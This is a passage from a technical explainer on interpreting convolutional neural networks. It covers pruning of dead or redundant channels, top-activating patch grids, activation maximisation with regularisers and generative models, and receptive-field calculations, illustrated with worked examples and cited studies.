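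- **Finding wrong labels.** Fifty images labelled "tiger cat" formed two clusters, one of which consisted of tigers.
- **Finding channels that contribute little.** The rows at the bottom of the heatmap responded sporadically to images of every category. One of these channels was always active in the bottom left corner of the picture and another along the border. The team could remove the bottom 74% of channels without lowering a standard accuracy score on ImageNet's evaluation images.
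- **Placing generated images.** The team ran 100 descriptions of scenery through Stable Diffusion, which generates images from text. Natural and urban scenes separated clearly in a middle layer, but some neighbouring points had no meaningful similarity.

The third case is the most relevant to pruning, the removal of parts of a network to make it smaller. The removed channels responded, but their responses did not separate the displayed categories, so a DeepEyes-style heatmap of maxima might have shown nothing wrong with them. Rahat-uz-Zaman and colleagues caution that a channel of little use for the selected categories may still be useful for others, a concern they partly addressed by measuring accuracy on the whole evaluation set. They also caution that the view becomes hard to read beyond about 100 images per category.

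Their user study is weaker evidence. Nine graduate students used the heatmap to pick misleading channels. All the channels they picked were in its bottom half, and removing every one of them left performance unchanged. But if the network performs as well without the bottom 74% of its channels, removing almost any selection from the bottom half would probably have given the same result.

### Does silent mean removable?

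A filter that outputs zero for every possible input is dead and can be removed without any loss. In a first layer, arithmetic can sometimes prove that a filter is dead. For the edge filter with rows of −1 0 1, pixels between 0 and 1, and a ReLU, the weighted sum can't exceed 3, so a bias of −3 makes the filter dead. With a bias of −2.9, it still responds to a perfect edge with an activation of 0.1, but a heatmap over ordinary photographs would probably show the two filters in the same colour.

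Pruning can also make a filter dead for every possible input. *DADP* (2026) describes a method that permanently removes individual connections during training. Once a filter has no connections left, the method deletes it, without needing a sample of images to show that it is dead.

In other cases, whether a filter looks dead depends on the sample. Suppose a filter responds to only one of ImageNet's thousand categories, and the categories are equally common. A random sample of 1,000 images has a 37% chance (0.999¹⁰⁰⁰) of containing no image from that category, and the filter would then look dead. With 5,000 images, the chance falls below 1%.

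Even a large sample can mislead if it comes from the wrong source. Pezzotti and colleagues examined AlexNet while it was being adapted from recognising objects to recognising picture styles. Patches from pictures labelled "Geometric Composition" activated hardly any of the filters in conv5. A heatmap over those pictures alone would have made most of the layer look dead, perhaps including a filter that responds to human faces.

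Pruning experiments confirm that the choice of images matters. *Engineering Resource-constrained Software Systems with DNN Components* (2026) reports that including misclassified images in the analysis let a pruning method remove more neurons from a classifier, but accuracy then dropped significantly. Different samples from the same dataset can give similar importance estimates. In *Importance Estimation for Neural Network Pruning* (2019), the importance of neurons, measured by removing them, had a correlation of about 96% between training and test images. However, *Speeding up convolutional networks pruning with coarse ranking* (2019) found noticeable differences between two runs of the same ranking method, especially for a large network on ImageNet.

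The number of neurons counted as dead depends as much on the threshold as on the sample. *Understanding Generalization, Robustness, and Interpretability in Low-Capacity Neural Networks* (2025) counts a neuron as dead only if it outputs zero for every validation image. By that standard, MNIST networks with 12 to 24 hidden neurons had no dead neurons, even with 95% of their weights removed. DeepEyes found that 10 of 20 filters were nearly silent on MNIST, but it used a looser criterion and examined a larger network early in training.

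In *Network Trimming*, Hu, Peng and colleagues (2016) measured the share of zeros among each channel's activations on 50,000 ImageNet images in VGG-16, a classifier with 13 convolutional layers. The average share ranged from 31% in the second layer to 93% in the last convolutional layer. A fixed cut-off of 90% would therefore remove channels mainly from late layers, where filters may output zero more often because they respond to rarer things. Hu and colleagues instead removed channels whose share of zeros was more than one standard deviation above their own layer's average. If the shares in a layer follow a bell curve, this rule selects about 16% of its channels, whether or not any are redundant.

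VGG-16 originally had the right label among its top five guesses for 88.4% of images. Removing mostly silent channels from two layers lowered this to 85.9%, and retraining raised it to 90.3%. Removing them from many layers at once lowered it to 46.7%, but retraining raised it to 89.6%. The mostly silent channels clearly contributed to accuracy, but the remaining channels could learn to make up for their loss.

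Hu and colleagues also trimmed an MNIST network with the same layer sizes as the one in DeepEyes. They kept the first layer at 20 filters and cut the second from 50 to 24 and the third from 500 to 252. After retraining, accuracy was 99.26%, compared with 99.31% before trimming. In DeepEyes, Pezzotti and colleagues judged from the activations that the second layer needed more filters than the first, and left it at 50. Several smaller networks can evidently do this task, so the success of one is weak evidence of which original filters were necessary.

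A more direct test removes one channel at a time, without retraining, and compares the damage with the channel's activity. Molchanov, Tyree and colleagues did this in *Pruning Convolutional Neural Networks for Resource Efficient Inference* (2016), using rank correlation, where 1 means two measures put the channels in the same order and 0 means no relation. For AlexNet on ImageNet, the correlation within layers was 0.09 for a channel's mean activation and −0.06 for a measure based on its share of zeros. A heatmap of either would have been almost useless for choosing which channels to remove. For networks adapted to recognise birds or flowers, the correlation for mean activation was higher, at 0.51 to 0.65, perhaps because such networks keep filters for objects that no longer occur in their inputs.

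Activity is a poor guide because the damage also depends on how later layers use the output. An activation of 0.04 multiplied by a weight of 100 contributes more than an activation of 3 multiplied by a weight of 1. Molchanov and colleagues therefore multiplied each activation by its gradient, which measures how much a small change in the activation would affect the network's error. This score's correlation with the damage was 0.58 for AlexNet on ImageNet and 0.60 to 0.81 for the adapted networks.

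*Measure gradients, not activations!* (2025) studies networks that learn by trial and error. It argues that low activation is a less reliable sign of inactivity in deep networks with shortcut connections and layers that rescale activations. Pruning the neurons that its gradient measure identified reduced performance only minimally. More elaborate scores based on activations can also work. For a small MNIST classifier, *Spectral structural distortion reveals redundant neurons in neural networks* (2026) reports that removing groups of low-scoring units did far less immediate damage than removing groups of high-scoring ones.

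Dead channels can also be revived instead of deleted. *BenthicDINO* (2026) notes that the image network ConvNeXt developed dead and redundant channels when trained on partly hidden images. Its successor revived these channels by adding a layer that makes channels compete.

### Does redundant mean removable?

Suppose two filters always have identical outputs, and a unit in the next layer gives them weights of 2 and 3. Deleting the second filter removes three fifths of their joint contribution. The unit will compute the same result only if the first weight is also raised to 5 or retraining has a similar effect. Deleting both filters because each has a duplicate would lose the pattern they detect.

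Safaai and colleagues tested how well a channel's neighbours can replace it. They removed 2,720 channels one at a time from classifiers trained on small photographs, then rebuilt each missing channel's output from eight others in the same layer. Where the removal caused more than trivial damage, the substitute helped in 84% of cases and recovered a median of 69% of the loss. Among channels equally relevant to the task, those their neighbours could reconstruct more accurately tended to show greater recovery, but the correlation was only 0.22. Safaai and colleagues call the effects modest but consistent.

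Similar weights are weaker evidence of redundancy than similar outputs. *Modelling and analysis of the 8 filters* (2025) discusses networks in which each filter in certain layers takes only one channel of the previous layer as input. Across these layers, the trained filters fall into a few clusters, with shapes like a smooth bump or an edge detector. Two filters can have the same nine weights and still produce unrelated activation maps if one takes its input from a channel that responds to fur and the other from a channel that responds to sky.

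## How are grids of the images that most activate a filter made?

A heatmap over many inputs can show that a filter responds strongly to something in a collection of photographs, but not what it responds to. To find out, a program can search the collection for the images that activate the filter most and lay them out in a grid for someone to look at. A program can also make a synthetic image without a collection, by adjusting the pixels until the filter responds strongly.

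### Searching a dataset

One pass through the data is enough for all the channels of a layer.

1. Run an image through the network and capture the layer's output.
2. For each channel, find the highest activation in its activation map and note the row and column.
3. Keep a list of the k best results so far for each channel. If the new activation beats the lowest one on the list, replace that entry with the new activation, its position and the name of the image.
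4. Repeat for every image in the dataset.
5. For each entry, return to the image and crop the receptive field of the winning unit.
6. Sort each channel's patches by activation and lay them out in a row or a square.

Suppose k is 3 and a channel's list holds 9.1, 8.4 and 7.7. If the next image's highest activation is 8.0, it replaces the 7.7, and a later image with 7.9 changes nothing. Keeping a running list takes much less storage than keeping every activation. AlexNet's conv5 produces about 2.2 billion activations for 50,000 photographs, but storing the top nine for each of its 256 channels takes only 2,304 entries.

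The patch to crop is easy to locate in a first layer. For the 3×3 edge filter with a stride of 1, the unit in row r and column c of the map covers rows r to r + 2 and columns c to c + 2 of the image. Patches in deeper layers are larger and take more arithmetic to locate. A unit in a fully connected layer such as fc6 can depend on the whole image, so there is no smaller patch to crop.

### The top regions for one unit

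Girshick and colleagues (2013) used an early version of this search to see what their network, R-CNN, had learned. R-CNN, introduced in *Rich feature hierarchies for accurate object detection and semantic segmentation*, finds objects by proposing many rectangular regions of a photograph and classifying each with a convolutional network. They treated one unit of pool5, the pooled output of the fifth convolutional layer, as if it were an object detector. They computed its activation on about 10 million regions from held-out images, sorted the regions by activation, removed overlapping ones and displayed the top 16.

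R-CNN typically proposes about 2,000 regions per photograph, many of which cover nearly the same area. Without the removal step, one dog could fill all 16 places. This step, called non-maximum suppression, goes down the sorted list and drops any region that overlaps too much with a higher-scoring one. Overlap is the area two regions share divided by the total area they cover. For example, two squares 100 pixels wide, one shifted 20 pixels to the side, have an overlap of 0.67 because they share 8,000 of the 12,000 pixels they cover.

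Pool5 has 6×6×256 = 9,216 units, but they compute only 256 different functions, because units in the same channel share a filter. A central unit covers 195×195 of the 227×227 input pixels, so almost everything in its top regions can affect its activation. Girshick and colleagues showed the top regions for six units, chosen as a representative sample. One unit responded to people, one to text, one to red blobs, and one to both dog faces and arrays of dots. The researchers avoided averaging each unit's regions, which would have blurred the dogs and dots together.

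### Nine images for a channel

Zeiler and Fergus (2013), in *Visualizing and Understanding Convolutional Networks*, instead searched ImageNet's 50,000 validation images for the patches that most activated each whole channel of a network similar to AlexNet. They showed the top nine for each channel as a 3×3 panel, rather than only the strongest, because several patches reveal the different structures that excite a channel, and so which changes in the input it tolerates. Beside each patch they placed a projection back to pixels, which shows the structure that caused the response. Nguyen and colleagues still described showing the top nine as common practice in 2019.

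Nine images are an extremely selective sample, so they show a reader what the channel's most extreme responses have in common and almost nothing about its ordinary ones. With 13×13 = 169 positions in each map, 50,000 images give a channel 8.45 million activations, and the panel shows about one in 940,000. Even if 93% of the activations were zero, the average in the last convolutional layer of VGG-16, the panel would show only about one in 66,000 of the positive ones. Counted by image, it shows one in about 5,600.

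### Choices that change the grid

A grid can only show patches from the dataset that was searched. The search always returns k patches, even if the channel barely responds to any of them, so the activation values should be printed next to the patches, as Girshick and colleagues did. Zeiler and Fergus searched validation images, while the Deep Visualization Toolbox takes its top nine from the training set. *NeurFlow* (2025) describes a much narrower search, over about 2,500 patches from images that the network had assigned to one category. The grid for a filter that responds to human faces would look quite different if the search covered only images classified as pineapples.

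Some programs crop the images first and run the network on the crops, so the crop size also has to be chosen. *NeurFlow* uses crops at 100%, 50% and 25% of the original dimensions, each overlapping the next by half. Neurons in lower layers tended to respond most to the small crops, and those in higher layers to the large ones. With only whole images, the pictures for lower-layer neurons would have been busier and less informative.

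The algorithm above scores by the channel's maximum activation, which favours a patch with one strong match. *VITAL* (Görgün, Schiele and Fischer, 2025) instead ranks patches by the channel's mean activation over all positions, which favours textures that fill the patch.

Taking one activation per image, as in step 2, keeps the panel varied. If a program ranks all activations together, neighbouring units in one photograph can crowd out other images. In the 5×5 edge image, six units tie at 3, so it could fill six of the nine places with almost identical crops. However, taking one activation per image hides repetition within an image, such as when a channel responds to every window of a building.

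A small k makes the result unstable. When Zeiler and Fergus followed each channel's single strongest patch through training, its appearance sometimes jumped because a different image now produced the strongest activation. A larger k helps only up to a point. *Circuit Insights* (2025), a paper on language models, reports earlier work in which using more than five to ten top examples added little. It also describes a method that stores a feature's top 1,000 activations and samples 15 of them uniformly, so the example ranked 900th is as likely to appear as the first. The ranks from which examples are drawn probably matter more than whether there are nine or 15 examples.

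At the border of an image, part of a receptive field may lie outside it. The crop is then smaller than the others, and the padding zeros can themselves cause the response. In the edge example with one ring of zeros, the filter gave −3 where the bright pixels met the padding on the right. The filter with its signs swapped would give +3 there, its highest activation for that image. Its top patch would be a uniformly bright strip two pixels wide, so a viewer could reasonably conclude that the filter detects brightness.

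Newer programs trim the patches further. *Mechanistic understanding and validation of large AI models with SemanticLens* (2025) describes cropping away any part of an image whose estimated relevance to the neuron is below 1% of the highest value. *NeuronEye* (2026) shows top patches for the features of a model that handles both images and text, and masks out the regions that do not activate the feature. Trimming makes a grid easier to read, but it removes surroundings that a viewer might have used to check whether the right parts were kept.

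### Building an image instead

Erhan, Bengio and others introduced the synthetic route in 2009 under the name activation maximisation. Training holds the images fixed and adjusts the weights, whereas activation maximisation holds the weights fixed and adjusts an image. Yosinski and colleagues write the goal as

x* = the image x that maximises a(x) − R(x)

where a(x) is the activation of the chosen unit and R(x) is a penalty that grows as the image becomes less natural. In practice they start from a random image and repeat the update

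x ← r(x + η ∂a/∂x)

The gradient ∂a/∂x gives the direction in which to change each pixel to raise the activation, and η sets the step size. The function r then makes the image slightly more regular, for example by blurring it. Using r instead of R allows regularising steps that do not correspond to the gradient of any penalty.

The edge filter shows the update at work. Take a 3×3 image that starts at 0 everywhere, where 0 stands for an average pixel, and use the weighted sum before any ReLU. The gradient is −1 0 1 in every row. With η = 0.1 and an r that multiplies each pixel by 0.9, each row changes as follows:

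```
            row of the image         activation
start        0      0     0             0
step 1     -0.09    0    0.09           0.54
step 2     -0.17    0    0.17           1.03
step 3     -0.24    0    0.24           1.46
limit      -0.90    0    0.90           5.40
```

The image settles into a dark-to-bright edge, a copy of the filter. Without r, the outer pixels would change by 0.1 at every step indefinitely. In deeper layers the gradient depends on the image, so the program has to recompute it at every step, and the final image can depend on the starting image.

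The target can also be a whole channel instead of a single unit. A single unit's gradient is zero outside its receptive field, so the pattern doesn't form in the rest of the image. When the target is the activations of the channel's whole map, the pattern can appear anywhere. *Feature Visualization* (Olah, Mordvintsev and Schubert, 2017) uses channel targets for most of its images.

### Why the images need regularising

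If r does nothing, the result for a deep unit is usually fine-grained noise that activates the unit strongly but has no recognizable content. Yosinski and colleagues tentatively suggest a reason. In AlexNet's first layer, the coarsest edge filters activate on average 17 times as strongly as the finest ones. For both kinds to influence a second-layer unit equally, the fine filters need weights about 17 times as large. A small change in a fine filter's activation then has 17 times the effect of the same change in a coarse one, so the gradient favours fine detail. Olah and colleagues point to another likely cause, the checkerboard patterns that pooling layers and strides above 1 leave in the gradient, but say that they do not fully understand the noise.

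Yosinski and colleagues combined four regularising methods. L2 decay multiplies every pixel by a number slightly below 1, as in the example, so that a few extreme pixels can't dominate. Gaussian blur mixes each pixel with its neighbours, which suppresses fine detail. Blurring is slow, so a program can apply one wider blur every few optimisation steps instead of a narrow blur at every step. For example, four blurs of width 1 are equivalent to one of width 2.

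The other two steps remove clutter. Even when one part of the image already shows the main object, the gradient elsewhere is rarely exactly zero, and those pixels drift into patterns of their own. Clipping by norm finds the pixels whose red, green and blue values are smallest taken together and sets them to zero. Clipping by contribution removes the pixels that matter least to the activation. An exact test would delete each pixel in turn and rerun the network, which takes 51,529 runs for a 227×227 image. Yosinski and colleagues estimate all the contributions from one gradient instead:

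contribution = |Σ x_c · ∂a/∂x_c|, summed over the three colours c

The two kinds of clipping can remove different pixels. A bright pixel in the middle column of the edge filter's patch has a large norm, but the filter's weight there is 0, so only clipping by contribution removes it.

Each step helped on its own, and combinations worked better. After reviewing images from 300 random combinations of settings, Yosinski and colleagues kept four:

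| Decay per step | Blur width | Blur applied | Pixels clipped by norm | Pixels clipped by contribution |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0.5 | every 4 steps | lowest 50% | none |
| 0.3 | none | never | lowest 20% | none |
| 0.0001 | 1.0 | every 4 steps | none | none |
| 0 | 0.5 | every 4 steps | none | lowest 90% |

They judged the third to be the best single choice. It tends to give coarse, smooth patterns, while the second gives fine ones and the first gives a few isolated regions, so one unit can have four quite different images. The published images are recognisable partly because people chose the settings by eye and hand-picked the main examples. The paper's supplement, though, shows one image for every filter in the five convolutional layers.

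### Waves, random shifts and diversity

Blurring removes real edges along with the noise. Olah and colleagues reduced the noise by having the program adjust waves instead of pixels. Any image is a sum of waves, from broad gradations of light to ripples a pixel or two wide, and a Fourier transform gives the strength and offset of each wave. The program stores the image as these numbers and changes them. It scales down the finer waves because they have much less energy in photographs than broad waves do. If a ripple's number counts for a tenth as much in the picture, the ripple needs ten times as many equal steps to reach a given strength. The program also replaces red, green and blue, which tend to rise and fall together in photographs, with three uncorrelated mixtures of them.

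This change of coordinates alters the path the search takes, but not which image has the highest activation. Olah and colleagues could not tell whether it only speeds up the search or also leads it to different images. It still seemed to reduce the noise with every other regulariser turned off.

The program also transforms the image at random before each of its 2,560 steps. It pads the image by 16 pixels, shifts it by up to 16, rescales it by up to 5%, rotates it by up to 5 degrees, shifts it again by up to 8 pixels and crops off the padding. A pattern survives only if it activates the target in most of these versions. An eye is still recognizable after moving two pixels, but a one-pixel checkerboard turns into its own negative when it moves by one pixel, so a response that depends on its exact alignment soon cancels out.

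A third addition deals with sameness. Nguyen and colleagues note that different random starts often lead to similar images, which hides the variety of things a unit may respond to. Olah and colleagues make several images at once and reward them for differing. For each image, they multiply the activation maps of every pair of channels i and j in a layer, position by position, and add up the products:

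G_ij = Σ a_i(x, y) · a_j(x, y)

The table G records which channels respond in the same places. The diversity term is minus the sum of the cosine similarities between the tables of different images, so it rises as the tables become less alike. Suppose a layer has two channels and two positions. In image A the channels' activations are 2 0 and 0 2, and in image B both are 2 0. Their tables are

```
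A:  4 0      B:  4 4
    0 4          4 4
```

and the similarity is 0.71. A mirrored copy of A, with 0 2 and 2 0, has the same table as A and a similarity of 1, so the program gains nothing by just moving things around.

Pushing the images to differ can also add details unrelated to the unit, such as stray eyes. For a unit that responds to balls, the diverse images showed several types of ball but did not separate footballs from golf balls as cleanly as sorting real photographs could.

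### What each route can show

Top images are photographs of real things, and a viewer can go down the list to see weaker responses. But if the list contains a bird on a branch, it is unclear whether the filter responds to the bird or the branch. A synthetic image contains mainly what raises the activation, plus whatever the regulariser favours, so it can show which of the things that usually appear together activates the filter.

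Top-activating images and synthetic images work best together. Olah and colleagues describe a unit that seemed to detect the tops of dogs' heads, because a single synthetic image for it showed eyes and downward curves. A more diverse set of synthetic images included some without eyes and one with upward curves, which suggested that the unit responded to fur texture instead. The top-activating images were broadly consistent with this, and one showed a spoon with the colour and texture of dog fur.

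Nguyen and colleagues synthesised images for the caption "A bird is sitting on a branch" using a network that writes captions, and got branches and trees with no birds. This suggested that the network might not need to see a bird to report one, so they tested it on a real photograph of a bird on a branch with the bird erased. The network still reported a bird.

Synthesis also needs no dataset, which helps when the training images are private, and it can produce combinations that no photograph contains. Maximising the "castle" and "candle" outputs of a classifier together produced something like a castle on fire. Synthesis can also reveal programming errors. When Nguyen and colleagues trained a network on images with the colour channels in the wrong order, the synthetic images had the wrong colours. A grid of top images would have looked normal, because the program that makes the grid crops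 its patches from the original files.

A synthetic image, however, shows only an extreme case, often one that no camera would record. The nine top images are also extreme cases, and may show only one of several kinds of pattern that a unit responds to. Olah and colleagues place the two methods on one scale, based on how tightly the search for a high activation is constrained. With no constraint, the search ends in noise, and with the strongest possible constraint, it can return only images from the dataset. Between these ends, a stronger constraint makes the images more realistic but increases the risk of introducing misleading associations.

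### Letting a generator draw the image

A neural network trained to produce realistic pictures supplies a much stronger constraint than blurring. In a method from 2016 that Nguyen and colleagues review, a generator G turns a code h of 4,096 numbers into an image, and the program adjusts the code instead of the pixels:

h* = the code h that maximises a(G(h)) − R(h)

Changing one number in the code alters many pixels in a coordinated way, so the image tends to show one whole pepper, whereas earlier methods scattered pieces of pepper across the frame. The images varied little and resembled the nine real images with the highest activations. A later method added a learned measure of realism and a little random noise at each step, which increased the variety.

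The drawback of using a generator is that it can be unclear where a detail comes from. If the image shows a whole pepper, the classifier may respond to whole peppers, or it may respond only to shiny green skin and the generator may have added the rest. Nguyen and colleagues found that their generator could also produce unrealistic images that were blurry, cut-up or wrongly coloured. This makes it less likely that the generator makes every image realistic, but it doesn't show whether a particular detail comes from the generator or the classifier.

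### Methods since 2025

Recent papers still use the 2017 recipe. *Representation Understanding via Activation Maximization* (Zhu and Cangelosi, 2025) applies Fourier coordinates and random transformations to channels in the middle of three convolutional networks and a transformer, with 1,000 steps per image. *SALVE* (2025) targets the features of a sparse autoencoder (SAE) and combines random transformations with penalties on large pixel values and on differences between neighbouring pixels.

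Görgün and colleagues found that such methods give repetitive, hard-to-read images on newer networks. They compared images made for ImageNet categories in ResNet50, a 50-layer classifier. One test was whether ResNet50 itself assigned the image to the intended category. Another was whether CLIP, a separate network trained on captioned pictures, did so:

| Images | Correct according to ResNet50 | Correct according to CLIP |
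|---|---|---|
| Fourier method of 2017 | 21% | 7% |
| MACO (2023) | 29% | 13% |
| VITAL (2025) | 99.9% | 67% |
| Real photographs | not given | 69% |

MACO also builds the image from waves, but it fixes their strengths at those of a typical photograph and adjusts only their offsets. VITAL adjusts the image until the activations in earlier layers have the same spread of values as they do for real reference images, rather than maximising the unit's activation. For a unit inside the network, the references are the patches that activate it most, each from a different image.

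VITAL compares two sets of activations by sorting both and matching values of the same rank. Suppose a channel's activations are 5, 1 and 9 for the synthetic image and 4, 0 and 2 for a reference. The 5 should then become 2, the 1 should become 0 and the 9 should become 4, and the program reduces the squared differences from these values. This discourages images that repeat an eye twenty times, because they have far too many high values in some channels. VITAL also weights activations by their estimated relevance to the target, so that the image for an ear does not include the grass behind many of the animals. An image for an inner unit takes two to three minutes to make.

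The improvement is large, but VITAL's images, unlike earlier synthetic images, are not independent evidence about a unit. If all the reference patches for a face unit show human faces, the method will steer the image towards human faces, even if the unit also responds to lions.

Other methods use diffusion models, which generate a picture by starting from noise and removing it in steps. *DEXTER* (Carnemolla, Pennisi and colleagues, 2025) searches for words. A language model fills the gaps in a sentence, Stable Diffusion generates an image from the sentence, and the target neuron's activation determines how to adjust the input to the language model. This produces a readable prompt as well as an image, and needs no dataset. An earlier method, DiffExplainer, adjusts the numbers that represent a prompt without requiring them to match real words. In a study with 100 participants, people favoured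 DEXTER's images for matching meaning and context, and DiffExplainer's for matching shape, texture and colour, so real words may be less suitable for a filter that responds to a texture with no name.

Zhou, Luo and colleagues (2026), in *A Distributional View for Visual Mechanistic Interpretability*, make that objection to prompts in general. Their method, EnergyDPS, skips the text. At each step of the diffusion process, the program estimates the finished picture, computes the target feature's activation for it and nudges the picture towards a higher one. If p(x) is the probability of an image under the diffusion model and s(x) is the activation, the aim is to draw images with probability proportional to

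p(x) · exp(β s(x))

where β sets the strength of the nudge. Take one kind of image with an activation of 0 and another that is 100 times rarer but has an activation of 5. With β = 1, the second gains a factor of e⁵, or about 148, and becomes roughly one and a half times as common as the first. With β = 0 the feature has no influence. Zhou and colleagues prefer this gradual reweighting to a cut-off, because most images that pass a high threshold only just pass it, and a slight change in the threshold can swap many of them. They support the argument with proofs and a two-dimensional simulation.

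They then tested the method on 100 random features from DINOv3, a recent vision model, using a variant of an SAE. They tuned each method to reach a similar activation. Four people and two AI models rated how clearly each set of four images conveyed a shared concept, from 1 to 4, without knowing which method had made the images. The people's ratings averaged 2.92 for EnergyDPS, 1.95 for DiffExplainer and 1.92 for MACO. The raters did not score the real images that most activate each feature, so the study does not show that EnergyDPS improves on simply searching for those images. Zhou and colleagues concede that favouring natural-looking images may hide unnatural patterns the model uses, and that EnergyDPS is slower and needs more memory than direct optimisation.

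*Deep Dreams Are Made of This* (2026) adapts activation maximisation to features inside diffusion models. The method starts from an image that the feature has already steered, adjusts the compressed code in which the model works, and decodes the result into a picture.

### Synthetic images for brains

The search for preferred images has also returned to neuroscience. *Structured Visual Landscape* (2026) uses Stable Diffusion to generate preferred images for both biological and artificial networks. *Letting the neural code speak* (2026) describes in words what a neuron in a monkey's visual cortex responds to, then tests the description on pictures from a text-to-image model. It ranks the neuron's predicted responses to these pictures against its predicted responses to 1.2 million ImageNet photographs. It also rotates the pictures, because the text-to-image model cannot draw an edge at the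 neuron's preferred angle when prompted.

In *Feature Visualization Recovers Known Cortical Selectivity from TRIBE v2*, Bladon and Bent (2026) synthesised still images for seven brain regions using TRIBE v2, a network that predicts brain activity from video and other inputs. They avoided generators because a face in the result might come from what the generator had learned about faces. Instead, they used Fourier coordinates and 3,000 steps, with five random starts per region. Maximising one region alone tended to activate many others, so they subtracted the average predicted activity of the rest of the cortex.

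For the fusiform face area, a region that responds more to faces than to other objects, every start produced some facial features. The best-scoring image had a predicted activation of 0.339, about four times the 0.080 for a photograph of a face. The comparison used only one photograph, but the gap suggests that the program had found an exaggerated stimulus, not a typical face. Allowing colour raised the score only to 0.343 and added fine, tinted texture over the face.

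The image with the clearest face, with a defined eye, brow, nose and mouth, also had a lower activation than another image for the same region. Bladon and Bent therefore recommend inspecting images from several runs to choose a representative one, rather than taking the one with the highest score. Their evidence is a visual judgement on a handful of images from one model. Choosing by inspection can also introduce bias, because a researcher who expects a face will tend to choose the image that looks most like one.

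## How can one tell which area of the input drives a unit?

To crop the top images for a deep channel, one must first identify the pixels that could have affected the channel's most active unit. The network's architecture determines this area, called the unit's receptive field. Usually only part of the field has much influence on the unit, and finding that part requires measurements on the trained network.

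### Receptive-field arithmetic

In any layer, each cell's receptive field has a width of r pixels, and the centres of neighbouring cells' fields are spaced j pixels apart. For the image itself, r and j are both 1.

A filter k cells wide takes in k neighbouring cells. The first of them covers r pixels, and each of the other k − 1 extends j pixels further. If the filter moves with a stride of s, neighbouring units in the new layer start s cells apart, which is s × j pixels. Each layer therefore changes the two numbers as follows, with the old spacing on the right-hand side of both lines:

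new r = r + (k − 1) × j

new j = j × s

A pooling window counts as a filter here. A ReLU acts on one cell at a time, so it changes neither number. In the worked example, the 3×3 edge filter gives a width of 1 + 2 × 1 = 3. The 2×2 pooling windows, moved one step at a time, increase it to 3 + 1 × 1 = 4, so each pooled unit depends on a 4×4 patch.

For AlexNet, with an input 227 pixels wide, the calculation runs:

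| Layer | Filter or window width | Stride | Receptive field width | Spacing afterwards |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| conv1 | 11 | 4 | 1 + 10 × 1 = 11 | 4 |
| pool1 | 3 | 2 | 11 + 2 × 4 = 19 | 8 |
| conv2 | 5 | 1 | 19 + 4 × 8 = 51 | 8 |
| pool2 | 3 | 2 | 51 + 2 × 8 = 67 | 16 |
| conv3 | 3 | 1 | 67 + 2 × 16 = 99 | 16 |
| conv4 | 3 | 1 | 99 + 2 × 16 = 131 | 16 |
| conv5 | 3 | 1 | 131 + 2 × 16 = 163 | 16 |

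The 3×3 filters of conv5 add 32 pixels to the width, while the 11×11 filters of conv1 add only 10, because the strides below conv5 have already spread its inputs out. The last pooling layer, pool5, adds another 32 pixels and doubles the spacing. *Computing Receptive Fields of Convolutional Neural Networks* (Araujo, Norris and Sim, 2019) gives the same final figures for AlexNet, a width of 195 and a spacing of 32. Its method is to work backwards from the output. For conv5, one unit depends on 3×3 cells of conv4, 5×5 of conv3, 7×7 of pool2, 15×15 of conv2, 19×19 of pool1, 39×39 of conv1 and 163×163 pixels.

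The field's position also depends on the padding. AlexNet's conv2 adds two cells of zeros on each side, at a spacing of 8 pixels, and conv3, conv4 and conv5 add one each, at a spacing of 16. The first field therefore starts 2 × 8 + 3 × 16 = 64 pixels to the left of the image. With columns and pixels numbered from 0, the conv5 unit in column u covers pixels 16u − 64 to 16u + 98. The unit in the middle column, 6, covers pixels 32 to 194. The unit in column 0 covers −64 to 98, so 64 of its 163 pixel columns lie outside the image. Only units in both columns 4 to 8 and rows 4 to 8 have fields entirely inside the image, which is 25 of the 169 units in each channel.

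In later networks, calculating a unit's receptive field narrows down the area much less. Araujo and colleagues list receptive field widths of 212 pixels for VGG-16, 483 for ResNet50 and 1,311 for one version of Inception. On a 224-pixel input, a 212-pixel field covers nearly the whole image, and the fields of the deepest networks on the list usually cover all of it. Shortcut connections also complicate the calculation because they give a unit several paths back to the image. The widest path sets the field if the paths line up, but if they don't, neighbouring units can have fields of different sizes. In one toy network with misaligned paths, one output depends on six inputs and the next on five.

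### Laying a small map over a large photograph

To overlay a 13×13 activation map on its photograph, programs often enlarge the map by blending the values of neighbouring cells according to distance. If one cell has the value 4 and its neighbour has 0, a pixel a quarter of the way from the first to the second gets 3.

Stretching the map to the edges of the image misplaces it slightly. Each cell becomes 227 / 13 = 17.5 pixels wide, although the centres of neighbouring receptive fields are 16 pixels apart. The first column is centred about 8 pixels from the left edge, but its receptive field is centred at pixel 17. The last column is off by the same amount in the other direction, and only the middle column is correctly placed. Centring each cell at 16u + 17, where u is its column or row number counted from 0, avoids this error.

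The size of the receptive fields causes a much larger problem. With blending, one active conv5 cell becomes a soft blob about 35 pixels wide, which might cover a dog's ear. The unit behind it can depend on 163 × 163 = 26,569 pixels, about a hundred times the 16 × 16 area set by the spacing between units. Its field shares 147 of its 163 columns with the field of the next unit in the row. Two units in the same row must be at least 11 cells apart for their fields not to overlap, and a row has only 13 cells. The response may therefore come from the ear, or from an eye or a collar some distance from the blob.

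A bright cell can also be consistently offset in one direction from the part of the image that caused it. For example, a 3×3 filter with a weight of 1 in the top right corner and 0 everywhere else copies the image but shifts it one pixel down and one pixel left. A shift of one cell in each of conv3, conv4 and conv5 would add up to 48 pixels on the photograph, and the overlay would not reveal it.

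These errors matter most when the outline of a map serves as evidence. *Quantifying Interpretations of Deep Visual Representations*, for example, evaluates hidden units by how well they mark out the parts of an image that show a given concept.

### Why the middle counts for more

The 163-pixel figure is an upper limit, and pixels near the centre of a field have more ways to influence the unit than pixels at its edge. Take a single row of pixels and three layers of filters, each three cells wide with every weight set to 1. A unit in the third layer depends on seven pixels. The number of separate paths from each pixel to the unit is:

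```
1   3   6   7   6   3   1
```

Without ReLUs, these counts are also the gradient of the unit's activation with respect to each pixel. In two dimensions, the row and column counts multiply, so the central pixel has 49 times the influence of a corner pixel.

As the number of layers grows, the counts approach a bell curve. Luo, Li and colleagues (2017), in *Understanding the Effective Receptive Field in Deep Convolutional Neural Networks*, prove this and call the region with non-negligible influence the effective receptive field. For n layers of equal weights, each k cells wide, the standard deviation of the curve is

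√(n(k² − 1) / 12)

For filters three cells wide, this gives:

| Layers | Full receptive field | Standard deviation | Two standard deviations either side |
|---|---|---|---|
| 6 | 13 | 2 | 8 |
| 24 | 49 | 4 | 16 |
| 96 | 193 | 8 | 32 |

Quadrupling the number of layers makes a unit's full receptive field almost four times as wide but only doubles the spread of the input's influence within it. In a deeper network, the influence is therefore concentrated in a smaller share of the field.

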